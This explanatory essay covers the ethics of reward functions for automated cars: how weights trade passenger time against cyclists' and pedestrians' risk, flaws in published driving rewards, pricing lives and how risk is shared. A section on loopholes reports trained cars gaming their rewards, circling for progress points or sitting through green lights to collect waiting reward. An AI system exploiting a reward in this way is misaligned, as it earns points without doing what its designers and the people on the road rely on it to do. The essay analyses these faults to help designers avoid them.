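# The Ethics of Reward Functions for Automated Cars and Other Robots

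## What is a reward function, and where does ethics enter it?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a machine's behaviour. Engineers write such rules, or have software infer them from examples, so that a car or robot behaves in ways that earn a high total. An automated car, which drives itself without a person supervising, should reach its destination, hit nobody, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law. These aims conflict many times in an ordinary trip, and the numbers determine which take priority. They also affect people outside the car who had no part in choosing them, for example by determining how closely the car passes a cyclist or whether a pedestrian has to wait at the kerb. The ethics of reward functions concerns what the numbers ought to be and who may set them. The same questions arise for robots that move among people, and for driver-assistance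 systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises and remains legally the driver.

### One drive across a city

Take a car that crosses a city in twenty minutes. Its software divides the trip into short steps, say of one second, and at each step it selects an action: brake, hold speed, move left. The rule that links every situation to an action is the car's policy. After each step the reward function produces a number, the reward, and the sum of these numbers over the trip is the return. Reinforcement learning is training by repeated trial, in which software adjusts the policy towards a higher return. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe its aim as a discounted total, in which later rewards count for less. With r₀ for the reward at the first step, r₁ for the next and so on, and γ for a number slightly below one:

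return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If γ is 0.99, a penalty due in a minute counts about 55 per cent as much as the same penalty now. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the car tries to minimise the total. Engineers use both forms, and the choice between them makes no moral difference.

The weights matter much more. Suppose the function subtracts one point for every second of the trip and w points for every second the car spends within a metre and a half of a cyclist. When the car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street, it can squeeze past at once, which puts it alongside for three seconds, or follow until the road widens, which adds twelve seconds to the trip. Leaving discounting aside, squeezing past loses 3w points and waiting loses 12. If w is 3, the car squeezes past and loses 9 points. If w is 5, it waits, because passing would lose 15. At the break-even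 value of 4, one second of a cyclist's exposure counts as much as four seconds of a passenger's time. The engineer who set w to 3 may have been thinking of a sluggish test drive and not of cyclists at all, but the car will still pass them closely.

Real functions have more terms, and Abouelazm and colleagues sort those in the research literature into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise, so a near miss carries no penalty. Some researchers scale the penalty with the speed of impact, and some vary it with what or whom the car hits, which in effect ranks the victims. Comfort mostly means the comfort of the people inside. The industry standard that Abouelazm and colleagues cite for it measures vibration reaching passengers' spines, and the published reward terms penalise hard acceleration and jerk,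 the rate at which acceleration changes. Frightening a cyclist lowers the reward only if somebody adds a term for closeness. Many published functions also have clear design faults, but even one without them would still set how much of one goal to give up for another.

### Four ways to give a car its target

In the narrow street example, an engineer wrote the cost function by hand, choosing its terms and weights. This has the advantage that anyone who can read the code can find the exchange rate and argue with it. But streets produce more kinds of situation than engineers can write terms for, and a fix for one tends to cause problems in another. In 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, a trade press article, Dr Lang of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto compares the work to "pushing down a gourd only to see a ladle pop up".

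With imitation learning, engineers don't have to write a reward function. They collect recordings of what drivers faced and what they did, and train a neural network to produce the same action in similar circumstances. Nobody specifies how much weight to give a cyclist's exposure to risk. The network reproduces whatever weight the recorded drivers' behaviour implied, so if they squeezed past cyclists, the car will too. Someone still has to choose whom to record and which recordings to keep. In 42HOW's account of Li Auto's imitation phase, the best data came "preferably from seasoned drivers", and someone has to decide who counts as seasoned and whether seasoned drivers are considerate.

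Another way is to ask people what they prefer. In one arrangement, people compare two short stretches of driving and pick the better one. Software then fits a reward model, which is a learned reward function, so that the chosen stretch gets the higher total, and reinforcement learning trains the policy against that model. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that did this for lane changes, and presents the general approach's need for only limited feedback as its strength. This also means that a small group of people can determine how a large fleet drives. *CoReVLA* (2025) collects preferences in an immersive simulator. When a person at the wheel takes over from the software, the training treats the takeover as a preference against what the software was doing. This records the driver's alarm but not that of a cyclist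 on the same virtual street, who cannot take over. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, fit the policy to one driver at a time, using a learned numerical summary of that person's habits, and in their user studies people recognised the result as each driver's own style. These are research systems. A buyer might well enjoy such a car, but an impatient driver's neighbours would have to share the road with a car that drives impatiently, without having been consulted.

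Developers can also apply rules to the output of the other methods. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that the driving-technology company Mobileye presents as a common language for industry and regulators. Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as a layer on top of the planning software that calculates the worst case for following, sideways movement and yielding, and keeps the car out of critical situations. Someone must still decide how bad a worst case to allow for, and allowing for worse cases makes the car slower to pull out. Such rules also only forbid certain actions. The rest of the car's training determines how it drives within them, and traffic law permits a good deal of inconsiderate driving.

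### What developers report about their own cars

Companies combine these methods, and the combinations have changed quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced hand-written commands with a single neural network during 2024, on city streets first and on highways at the end of September. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is driver assistance. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting exemptions from the European rules for such systems, describes a network whose learned behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla no longer relies on imitation alone. The 2026 release notes reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* list an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning, added rewards for safer handling of small animals, and a reduction in "minor tailgating". So people at Tesla judged that safer handling of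 small animals was worth an extra reward and that the car had been following too closely.

Ashok Elluswamy, the Tesla vice-president in charge of this software, defends human data as a source of values. In a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that self-driving cars constantly meet "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive round a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, and that training on human data gives them values "aligned with what humans value". That conclusion is hasty, because the network learns only how some drivers behave in the clips Tesla kept. The recordings come from Tesla's own fleet, and Tesla uses software to select the samples it considers most valuable. People also drive in ways they would not defend if asked, such as tailgating.

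Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, now relies much less on recordings of human driving. The company once depended heavily on manual driving data, but its cars' own mileage now far exceeds it, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Training runs in two loops. In simulation, the driving software receives rewards and penalties for its actions. On the road, evaluation software named the Critic flags poor driving, the developers generate better alternatives as training data, and the revised software goes back through simulation and a safety review before release. The Critic checks for lapses in safety and legal compliance, as well as how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Feedback from riders and communities feeds the same process. A separate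 onboard layer then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail.

Neither post gives the weights, so an outsider cannot tell how much delay Waymo accepts to leave a cyclist more room. But once a fleet learns mainly from its own driving, it repeats whatever behavior the Critic lets through. The people who tune the Critic then set the moral norms for the fleet's driving, which recorded drivers used to set.

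Other developers' accounts fit between these two. Li Auto moved from imitation to reinforcement learning with synthetic data and simulation, and 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025) dates the release of the resulting driver model to August 2025. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye trains its decision-making by reinforcement learning with many simulated road users at once, and that an independent "Guardian" layer checks each decision. The London company Wayve relies on end-to-end learning, which turns sensor data directly into driving decisions; Shirouzu, reporting for Reuters in July 2026, contrasts this with the older use of preset rules. A Waymo executive told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces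 risks. Waymo competes with the companies it was criticising, but the point has some ethical weight, because outsiders can inspect a separate layer of rules much more easily than a trained network.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. Developers are using it again, now in cars that learned to drive by copying people, so they are again deciding in numbers what good driving is.

### Crossings, left turns and crash dilemmas

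Public debate about the ethics of automated cars long focused on the instant before a crash. In a trolley case, named after a philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram, every option causes harm. For example, the car must either hit three children or swerve and kill its passenger. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 for paying less attention to such cases and more to crossings and left turns.

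One of his four objections is that the cases may not be possible. The collision has to be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to determine who is harmed. A car whose systems have failed lacks that control. A working car at low speed might have it, but then the pedestrian could die where the passenger would only be hurt, so the choice would no longer be between one life and another. At speeds that would kill the passenger too, the car has little room to steer. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from about the same time, he says that the combination "looks pretty impossible to me". In the article, he claimed only that the two assumptions are in tension, which is all his argument supports.

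Himmelreich also objected that trolley cases suit a car that follows an explicit principle, but engineers increasingly train networks that contain no explicit principle, so the cases do not address the important design decisions. Trolley cases elicit moral verdicts from individuals, while he thought a divided society needs a political one. They also assume certain outcomes, whereas a real car has only probabilities that a crash is coming and that swerving will help. A principle for choosing between certain deaths may not help in weighing a two per cent risk to one person against a slight risk to several. Himmelreich added that people's intuitions about such stylised stories may be poor evidence anyway.

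Himmelreich's positive argument starts from a car approaching a crossing with limited visibility. A person told to "slow down" knows roughly what to do, but a machine's instructions must specify how much to slow, given the car close behind and the likelihood of pedestrians in that neighbourhood at that hour. He called this the challenge of specificity, and he did not think that copying human drivers avoids it. He cited studies in which drivers yielded differently from place to place and discriminated by pedestrians' age, race and income. A network that imitates those drivers may learn to discriminate too, without being programmed to. Pedestrians may also treat an automated car differently, for instance by stepping out because they expect it to stop, so recordings of how they behave around human drivers would be misleading training data.

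The other challenge is scale. One person's approach to crossings makes little difference overall if they drive reasonably, but a fleet applies the same setting at every crossing. By August 2026 Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, a distance that would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year 20,000 years. A change in how the cars approach crossings can therefore cause or prevent a significant number of injuries, even if it is too slight for a pedestrian to notice. Himmelreich gave an example of how such a setting might come about. American courts tie damages partly to the victim's lost income, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its liability constant has a reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. An engineer could build that in simply by using expected damages as the cost of a collision.

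Some engineers dismiss crash dilemmas because they believe they never happen. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* replies that people drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, on one estimate, so a dilemma that arose once in 12 billion miles would still arise about 1,000 times a year. Nobody has measured the actual rate, but at this supposed one, a company that had driven 200 million miles would have had about a one in sixty chance of meeting a dilemma. A company's failure to meet one so far therefore proves very little. Himmelreich conceded that rare cases will occur in the long run, and he did not rest his argument on rarity.

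Freewheeling also widens the definition of a trolley case to include any choice among actions that all foreseeably lead to harm. The author recalls a father on an icy road at night who ran over a rabbit because braking might have caused a fatal skid, and counts this as a trolley case. Himmelreich's stricter conditions exclude it because the skid was only a risk. Under the wider definition, most of the disagreement disappears, because the rabbit, Elluswamy's puddle and the cyclist on the narrow street all involve trade-offs of risk, which is what Himmelreich wanted people to discuss.

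Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, disagree with both sides. They argue that uncertainty does not make trolley cases useless, since a thought experiment can include a switch that works 80 per cent of the time. But they deny that a car should be made to act in a certain way just because that would be right in a trolley case. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would train the car on many crash scenarios so that it does the right thing in them. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even make it crash more often. If the second programmer is right, following the principle of saving the most lives means choosing a car that, in a few rare cases, veers into five people instead of one. The principle applies to the whole training regime, and the car's behaviour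 in any one scenario results from that regime.

This argument is persuasive within limits, and it explains why choosing training data is already an ethical decision. But it assumes that training on crashes makes the software drive worse in other situations. The size of that effect is an empirical question, and a separate layer of rules like Waymo's may reduce it, because engineers can forbid a manoeuvre there without retraining the driving software. Such a layer would still need a ranking of harms in case every available path failed its checks.

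### Measuring driving style

The moral questions in ordinary driving come from driving style, which is the stable pattern of speed, following distance, yielding and lane changing. Aggressive driving gains time or priority by putting added risk or pressure on others. Assertive driving means taking one's turn promptly and visibly without forcing anyone to brake or give way. Defensive driving keeps wider margins than the manoeuvre needs and yields when in doubt. A reward function has to express these differences as quantities.

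Headway is the time a following car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, two seconds of headway is about 28 metres and half a second is about 7 metres. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Headway can be short even when no collision is imminent. For example, a car 7 metres behind another at the same speed has a headway of half a second, but the distance between them is not shrinking. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision as a signal of danger because a small value calls for an immediate response, while a short headway may not. Headway is a better guide to aggression because the driver in front feels the pressure whether or not the gap is closing.

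The accepted gap is the interval in oncoming traffic that a driver will use to turn or merge. Suppose a left turn across traffic takes four seconds. A car that sets off when the oncoming vehicle is four and a half seconds away is aggressive, because the other driver has to brake or trust that the turn will finish in time. A car that goes promptly into a seven-second gap is assertive, if the oncoming driver can keep a steady speed. A car that passes up a seven-second gap and waits for one of twelve seconds is defensive, and it may frustrate the drivers queueing behind it. These figures are illustrative, and a wet road would change them. The aggressive and assertive turns differ in how the other driver has to respond, so a log of the car's own movements is not enough to distinguish them.

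The same limit applies to some figures that companies publish. Tesla reports 83 to 95 per cent fewer harsh accelerations with its system engaged than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The company concedes that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. Even a controlled count would miss a smooth, close pass of a cyclist, because it involves no harsh acceleration.

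Even speeding, which looks like the easiest thing to measure, needs a baseline. One exemption Tesla seeks would let its system exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. The company says that in 708 European samples of driving above the limit, the car stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases. The car was speeding by the posted limit but driving normally by the standard of nearby traffic, and only its actual speed matters to someone waiting to cross. Abouelazm and colleagues found no established standard for safety, progress or comfort that a designer could use directly in a reward function, so whoever builds the car largely chooses these baselines and thresholds.

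## How do reward functions for driving go wrong?

Training finds whatever behaviour earns the highest return, including behaviour the engineers would have rejected if they had foreseen it. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward function scores highly and what it should. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) looked for misspecification in 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the reward functions in detail and wrote to the researchers who designed them for information missing from the papers.

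Knox and colleagues apply eight "sanity checks" to the functions. Five of these reveal faults. A reward function may reward a way of driving instead of a result, rank two drives in an order that people would reject, allow too much risk, contain a loophole, or leave out something that matters. The other three reveal warning signs: the function counts the same outcome twice, its designers tuned it by trial and error, or they described it incompletely. Designers can count an outcome twice by accident, for example by penalizing both collisions and repair bills, which both include the damage to the car.

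### Rewarding a way of driving instead of the result

A car in training finds out whether it arrived only at the end of a trip, after thousands of steps, so it is hard to determine which steps helped. Engineers therefore use reward shaping, which adds points along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping near the centre of the lane. Reward shaping is unsafe when the added points change which policy earns the highest total.

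Suppose a reward function subtracts points for every metre between the car and the centre of its lane. A considerate driver passing a row of parked cars moves over a little in case a door opens. The function penalises this, so a car that stays in the centre scores better until a door opens. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

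Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications shaped their rewards in this way, and thought two more arguably did. Researchers rewarded overtaking, steering straight and staying out of the oncoming lane, and one team penalised having the turn signal on. Eight of the 13 were among the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight separated the hints from the real goal, and only one discussed the harm that hints can do. In that paper, the racing cars missed the fastest line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

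Genuine goals can conflict too. A penalty for using fuel might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but people do want to save fuel, and avoiding a collision will easily outweigh a correctly weighted penalty. Shaping differs because it rewards behaviour that nobody wants for its own sake, such as staying in the centre of the lane, so any safety the car gives up to do it brings no benefit in return. Engineers can also shape rewards safely. In the best-known method, the car gains reward for reaching a more promising position and loses it again when it leaves, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

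Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared the two approaches in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The shaped reward came from an older system called Roach and gives points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. The simpler reward gives points for the share of the route completed. When the software learned from small batches of experience, its driving score was 34 with the shaped reward and 21 with the simple one. With batches four times as large, it scored 2 with the shaped reward and 38 with the simple one. Larger batches let developers train on far more data, so a shaped reward that improves results in a small experiment can limit them in a large one.

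### Loopholes

A loophole is a way to collect points without doing what the points were meant to reward. In the standard example, a car that earns points for forward motion drives in circles and never arrives. Researchers often call this reward hacking, but Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair because it blames the software for correctly maximising what people wrote. Knox and colleagues saw no loopholes this blatant in the driving papers, and suspected that researchers had already noticed the worst cases and adjusted their rewards until the behaviour stopped.

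Jaeger and colleagues found a subtler loophole in the Roach reward. A car waiting at a red light gets the maximum reward for speed, because its desired speed there is zero, and it runs no risk of hitting anything while it stands still. Lights in the simulator have long reds and short greens, so early in training some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed as they approached a green light, in one illustrated case from 4 to 3 metres per second, presumably to improve their chance of catching the red. The simpler reward closes this loophole because it gives at most 100 points per route and none for waiting.

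### Scoring a crash above staying parked

In normal circumstances, everybody would rather a car stayed parked than set off and crashed halfway. Knox and colleagues could estimate the scores for both outcomes in nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

Reward functions for driving usually go wrong because points for progress accumulate at every step while the penalty for a crash comes once. CARLA, a driving simulator introduced in 2017, has a reward function published by its creators that gives one point per metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues reconstructed it, the function deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It deducts two points, 100,000 times as much, for being entirely in the wrong lane. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that drives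 500 metres and wrecks itself in the oncoming lane scores 501, while a parked car scores zero.

Penalties for delay can produce the same result while the car is on the road. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel et al., 2025) describes a car whose route is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait as long as necessary. If the car loses one point for every second it waits and 60 points for a collision, waiting more than a minute loses more points than driving into the obstacle. The engineer who set the collision penalty may have thought it severe, since it is 12 times the penalty for a five-second wait.

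### How much risk does a reward function accept?

Two functions ranked the parked car above the crash. To test these further, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the function scored driving no better than staying parked. Suppose the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The function is indifferent between driving and parking when

score(parked) = p × score(completed) + (1 − p) × score(crashed)

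The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crash. The crashed trip adds half a trip of driving, so at the indifference point

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × length of trip

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, loses C points if it crashes halfway, and scores 0 if it stays parked. A completed trip scores 10 and a crashed one scores 5 − C. Because each kilometre earns a point and each crash takes away C, driving scores the same on average as parking when the car crashes once every C kilometres. With a penalty of 100, for example, the car completes 9.5 trips (95 km) for every crash and drives another 5 km before crashing. If C is below 5, even a car that is certain to crash halfway scores better than a parked one.

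The published functions were very lenient. One, from a 2018 paper on junctions where the car's view is blocked, gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimated the crossing at about 20 metres and calculated an indifference point of roughly five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine, from a 2019 system for driving among crowds, had a collision penalty that grew with the square of the speed at impact. Its indifference point was one crash every 1.02 km.

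For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for American drivers from police-reported collisions. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for drunkenness. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a drunk driver of that age, and even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often. On these estimates, a drunk teenager crashes about once in 2,000 km. An engineer in the invented case would therefore need a crash penalty of about 2,000 points to require driving even that safe, and about 75,000 to require driving as safe as the same teenager's when sober.

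The indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. A capable car with a penalty of 100 will still avoid collisions, because each one loses it points. But with that penalty, the car also gains from any manoeuvre that earns one extra point and adds less than a one per cent chance of a crash, if we ignore the points a crash would lose it from the rest of the trip. A single penalty for crashes also does not account for who gets hurt, and therefore for how the risk is shared among the people nearby.

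### What designers left out, and how they chose the numbers

Leaving something out of a reward function gives it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues listed eight things that a reward function for driving should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They studied ten functions closely and judged that each lacked at least one of these, though they called this judgement highly subjective. In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues counted nine publications that left out comfort entirely. For people outside the car, the most serious omission is often the lack of a penalty for near misses.

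A designer who adds a term to a reward function must still decide how to measure it. If progress is measured as the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the taxi that cancels. Passengers' experience is even harder to measure. For example, a car that brakes safely but later than a person would can frighten its passengers, who for a moment do not know whether it has detected the danger.

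Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a function, trained a car with it, watched the result and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. A function designed this way may suit only the simulator, learning software and length of training that the team happened to use. The team's real standard is also its own sense of what looks right, which it has not written down and nobody else can examine. Knox and colleagues accept adjustments when designers learn something about the goal itself from watching the car. An engineer who sees a test car brush past a cyclist and realises that the function ignores how close the car passes should add a term for that.

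Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive. These details can matter as much as the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of one second, a penalty a minute away keeps 55 per cent of its value, as noted earlier. With the same discount factor and steps of a tenth of a second, which several of these teams used, it keeps about 0.2 per cent. A reader therefore needs both the discount factor and the length of the step to tell how much a crash a minute ahead counts.

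### Do these faults persist?

The survey covers research prototypes that mostly drove in simulators, so it is not a verdict on cars that carry passengers. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the safety standards of real roads. They also had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and they left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. They expected other reasonable assumptions to give the same broad result, and the margins for most of the functions are wide enough to make this easy to believe.

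Researchers also have a reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that is just starting to learn may learn never to move if it loses thousands of points for every collision. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. That seems right, so a low penalty is defensible during training but not in the reward function that defines the final goal.

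Work from 2025 and 2026 fixes some problems with earlier reward functions and repeats others. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) complain that reward design still receives too little attention. Their function adds a penalty that grows as the car comes dangerously close to other vehicles or obstacles. It does not punish the car for running out of time, so waiting at a junction is penalised less. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, the function reduced collisions by 21 per cent on average compared with earlier rewards. But it still rewards the car for staying near the centre of the lane, and the team tuned the weight on crashes and arrivals by experiment. They also leave yielding to pedestrians at crossings to other research.

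Shaping is still common elsewhere. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward that adds points for speed and subtracts them for distance from the lane centre. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car would also earn by staying parked. Designers also still use trial and error. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first rewarded its car for every second in motion, found the result "too conservative", and switched to a reward for high speed, with a one-point penalty for a crash.

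The reward in *CaRL*, which closed the loophole at the green light, appears to fail the test of the parked car. A full route earns 100 points, and a crash ends the drive and deducts one point. Leaving smaller penalties aside, a car that crashes halfway scores about 49 points, while a parked car scores zero. Yet cars trained with this reward hit far fewer pedestrians and vehicles than cars trained with Roach's, because a crash stops them from earning points for the rest of the route. This is good evidence that ranking a crash above staying parked does not by itself produce a reckless car. The flaw would matter when a car could not make a trip safely, such as in thick fog, because setting out would still score higher than staying parked unless the car crashed within the first 1% of the route.

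Some lenient collision penalties are excusable because the agents being trained are simulated road users. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. It can drive on afterwards, so an agent that hits somebody and then reaches its goal still comes out 0.25 ahead. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw the collision penalty at random for each agent, to fill the simulator with different kinds of driver, including careless ones. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is never larger than the reward for eight waypoints along the route, and it may be close to zero.

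*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses numbers that are harder to excuse. Its reward function gives the car 25 points for arriving, deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle, and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. The extra five-point deduction reflects the greater vulnerability of people on foot or on bicycles. But counting only these terms, three arrivals make up for hitting five pedestrians. Methods of this kind can limit danger through a separate constraint, so the reward alone does not determine how the car will drive, but all the protection then has to come from outside the reward.

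The design in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) handles crashes better. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. If the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, however much progress the car made, and the car can earn no points afterwards. Otherwise the score comes mainly from progress, and poor driving can reduce the points for progress but not below zero. A car that stands still should therefore score higher than one that crashes in the same stretch. The car keeps its points from earlier stretches, so the design corrects the choice at the moment of danger but not necessarily the score of a whole drive.

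These individual cases cannot show whether faulty rewards have become rarer since the survey. They do show that researchers still publish them, even though anyone can run several of the checks with pencil and paper. How easy the checks are bears on whether such a flaw is blameworthy. Commercial developers may do better, but outsiders cannot check because companies such as Waymo and Tesla do not publish their reward weights.

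### Putting a price on every outcome

Designers tune weights by hand partly because they have no principled way to add minutes, broken laws and injuries together. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. The reward for a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects, and designers would not need weights. For outcomes without a market price, a designer could ask how much people would pay to obtain or avoid them.

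Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If people will each pay $116 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, 100,000 of them will pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life, and $11.6 million is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2020. If a reward function included such a price, anyone who read the function could see how much convenience it trades for safety and compare that with what the government spends on safer roads.

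There are serious moral objections, because what people will pay depends on their wealth. If the software used local figures, it would favor less careful driving where people are poor, the same result that Himmelreich feared from damages tied to income. Using a single figure for everyone avoids this, but that figure reflects a political decision to treat lives as equal rather than what these particular people would pay.

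Reward functions can also lead cars to put people at risk without their consent. Someone who buys a safer car pays for the added safety and benefits from it. But when an automated car saves time by passing close to a cyclist, the passenger gains the time and the cyclist takes the risk. The passenger's gain may outweigh the cyclist's risk, but the cyclist didn't agree to the trade and isn't compensated for it.

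Adding up benefits and harms also lets many tiny benefits outweigh a death. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars, an invented but plausible figure, then 580,000 hours are worth one statistical life. A car company could save that much time by shortening 35 million trips by one minute each. Many people would deny that any number of saved minutes can justify a death. Defenders of pricing answer that societies make this trade whenever they allow traffic to go faster than walking pace, and that any reward function with terms for both time and collisions contains such a price. They are right, and this is a good reason to state the price openly, but it doesn't follow that the total should decide every case. A designer can also cap the risk that the car may impose on any one person.

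A realistic price on a death does not guarantee a strict safety standard either. Suppose that each kilometre of driving brings a net benefit of one dollar and that deaths are the only cost. By the earlier calculation, driving breaks even at one death every 11.6 million km. A fleet that had covered Waymo's 200 million miles could have killed about 28 people before the function scored it below a fleet that never drove.

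### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed another response in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They accept that designers will make mistakes, and have the software treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted instead of as the final word. A designer writes a function with certain situations in mind, and it presumably leads to good behaviour in those. Many other functions would have led to the same behaviour there, and the software keeps all of them in play. In the language of probability:

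P(true goal | written function) ∝ P(written function | true goal) × P(true goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is high for any goal that the written function would have served well in the situations the designer had in mind. The last term is how plausible the goal was to begin with.

Suppose an engineer develops a reward function on motorways, where there are no cyclists, and includes no term for them. Software that applies the function literally gives cyclists' safety a weight of zero. Under inverse reward design, the software also considers other possible weights, including a huge penalty for driving close to cyclists, which would have produced the same driving on the motorway. The missing term is therefore no evidence that the engineer did not care about cyclists. When the car first meets one, it can allow for the possibility of a large penalty and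 keep well back. The weight on following distance is much better evidence of what the engineer wanted, because there were always other vehicles around the car on the motorway.

Knox and colleagues describe the method as learning a single reward function that explains aspects of several hand-written ones. This would make a team's history of trial and error useful, because each version records what somebody thought would work in a particular setting. But they point out that methods for learning rewards have traditionally learned only the weights, so people still have to list what the weights apply to. If nobody lists closeness to cyclists, the software can't represent uncertainty about how much it matters. There also seems to be no way to confirm that a learned function is right without already knowing the right one, although the comparison of a crash with a parked car works on learned functions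 too.

A car that treats everything its designer failed to mention as dangerous may stop for a plastic bag, forcing the drivers behind it to stop too. A more basic limit is that the method recovers only what the designer wanted. If the engineer thought a fast trip justified frightening a cyclist, software that infers this correctly will pass just as closely as before.

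## How much risk may the car impose, and on whom?

Whether a car may pass a cyclist closely depends on how much danger it may create for other people and how it should share out the danger it cannot avoid. The transport researcher Goodall (2020) notes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that driving at a reasonable speed would carry risk even with perfect sensors and hardware that never failed.

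A car's position in its lane moves this risk from one person to another. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent in which an automated car travels in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The automated car moves away from the truck and towards the small car to keep the expected harm low, because a collision with the small car would be less severe. Nobody gets hurt on almost every trip, but over millions of miles truck drivers will have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to the exchange. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) replaces the small car with a cyclist. Moving away from the truck then protects the automated car's passengers but endangers the cyclist.

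Following distance also affects who bears the risk. If automated cars leave longer gaps behind vehicles that do unusually severe damage in a crash, a larger share of their remaining collisions will be with small, cheap cars. Goodall warns that the owners of those cars may mostly have low incomes.

### A cyclist and an oncoming car

In a hypothetical case, an automated car with one passenger catches up with a cyclist while traffic approaches in the opposite lane. The car can pass close and stay in its own lane, or pass wide and cross the centre line. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which ranges from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury). Per million passes, passing close gives the cyclist a risk of 2.4 and the passenger 0.2, while passing wide gives the cyclist 0.8 and the passenger 2.0.

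Suppose the cyclist's risk of 2.4 comes from four collisions per million passes with a severity of 0.6, and the passenger's risk of 2.0 comes from 2.5 head-on collisions per million passes with a severity of 0.8. A fleet that makes ten million close passes will then hit about 40 of the cyclists it passes.

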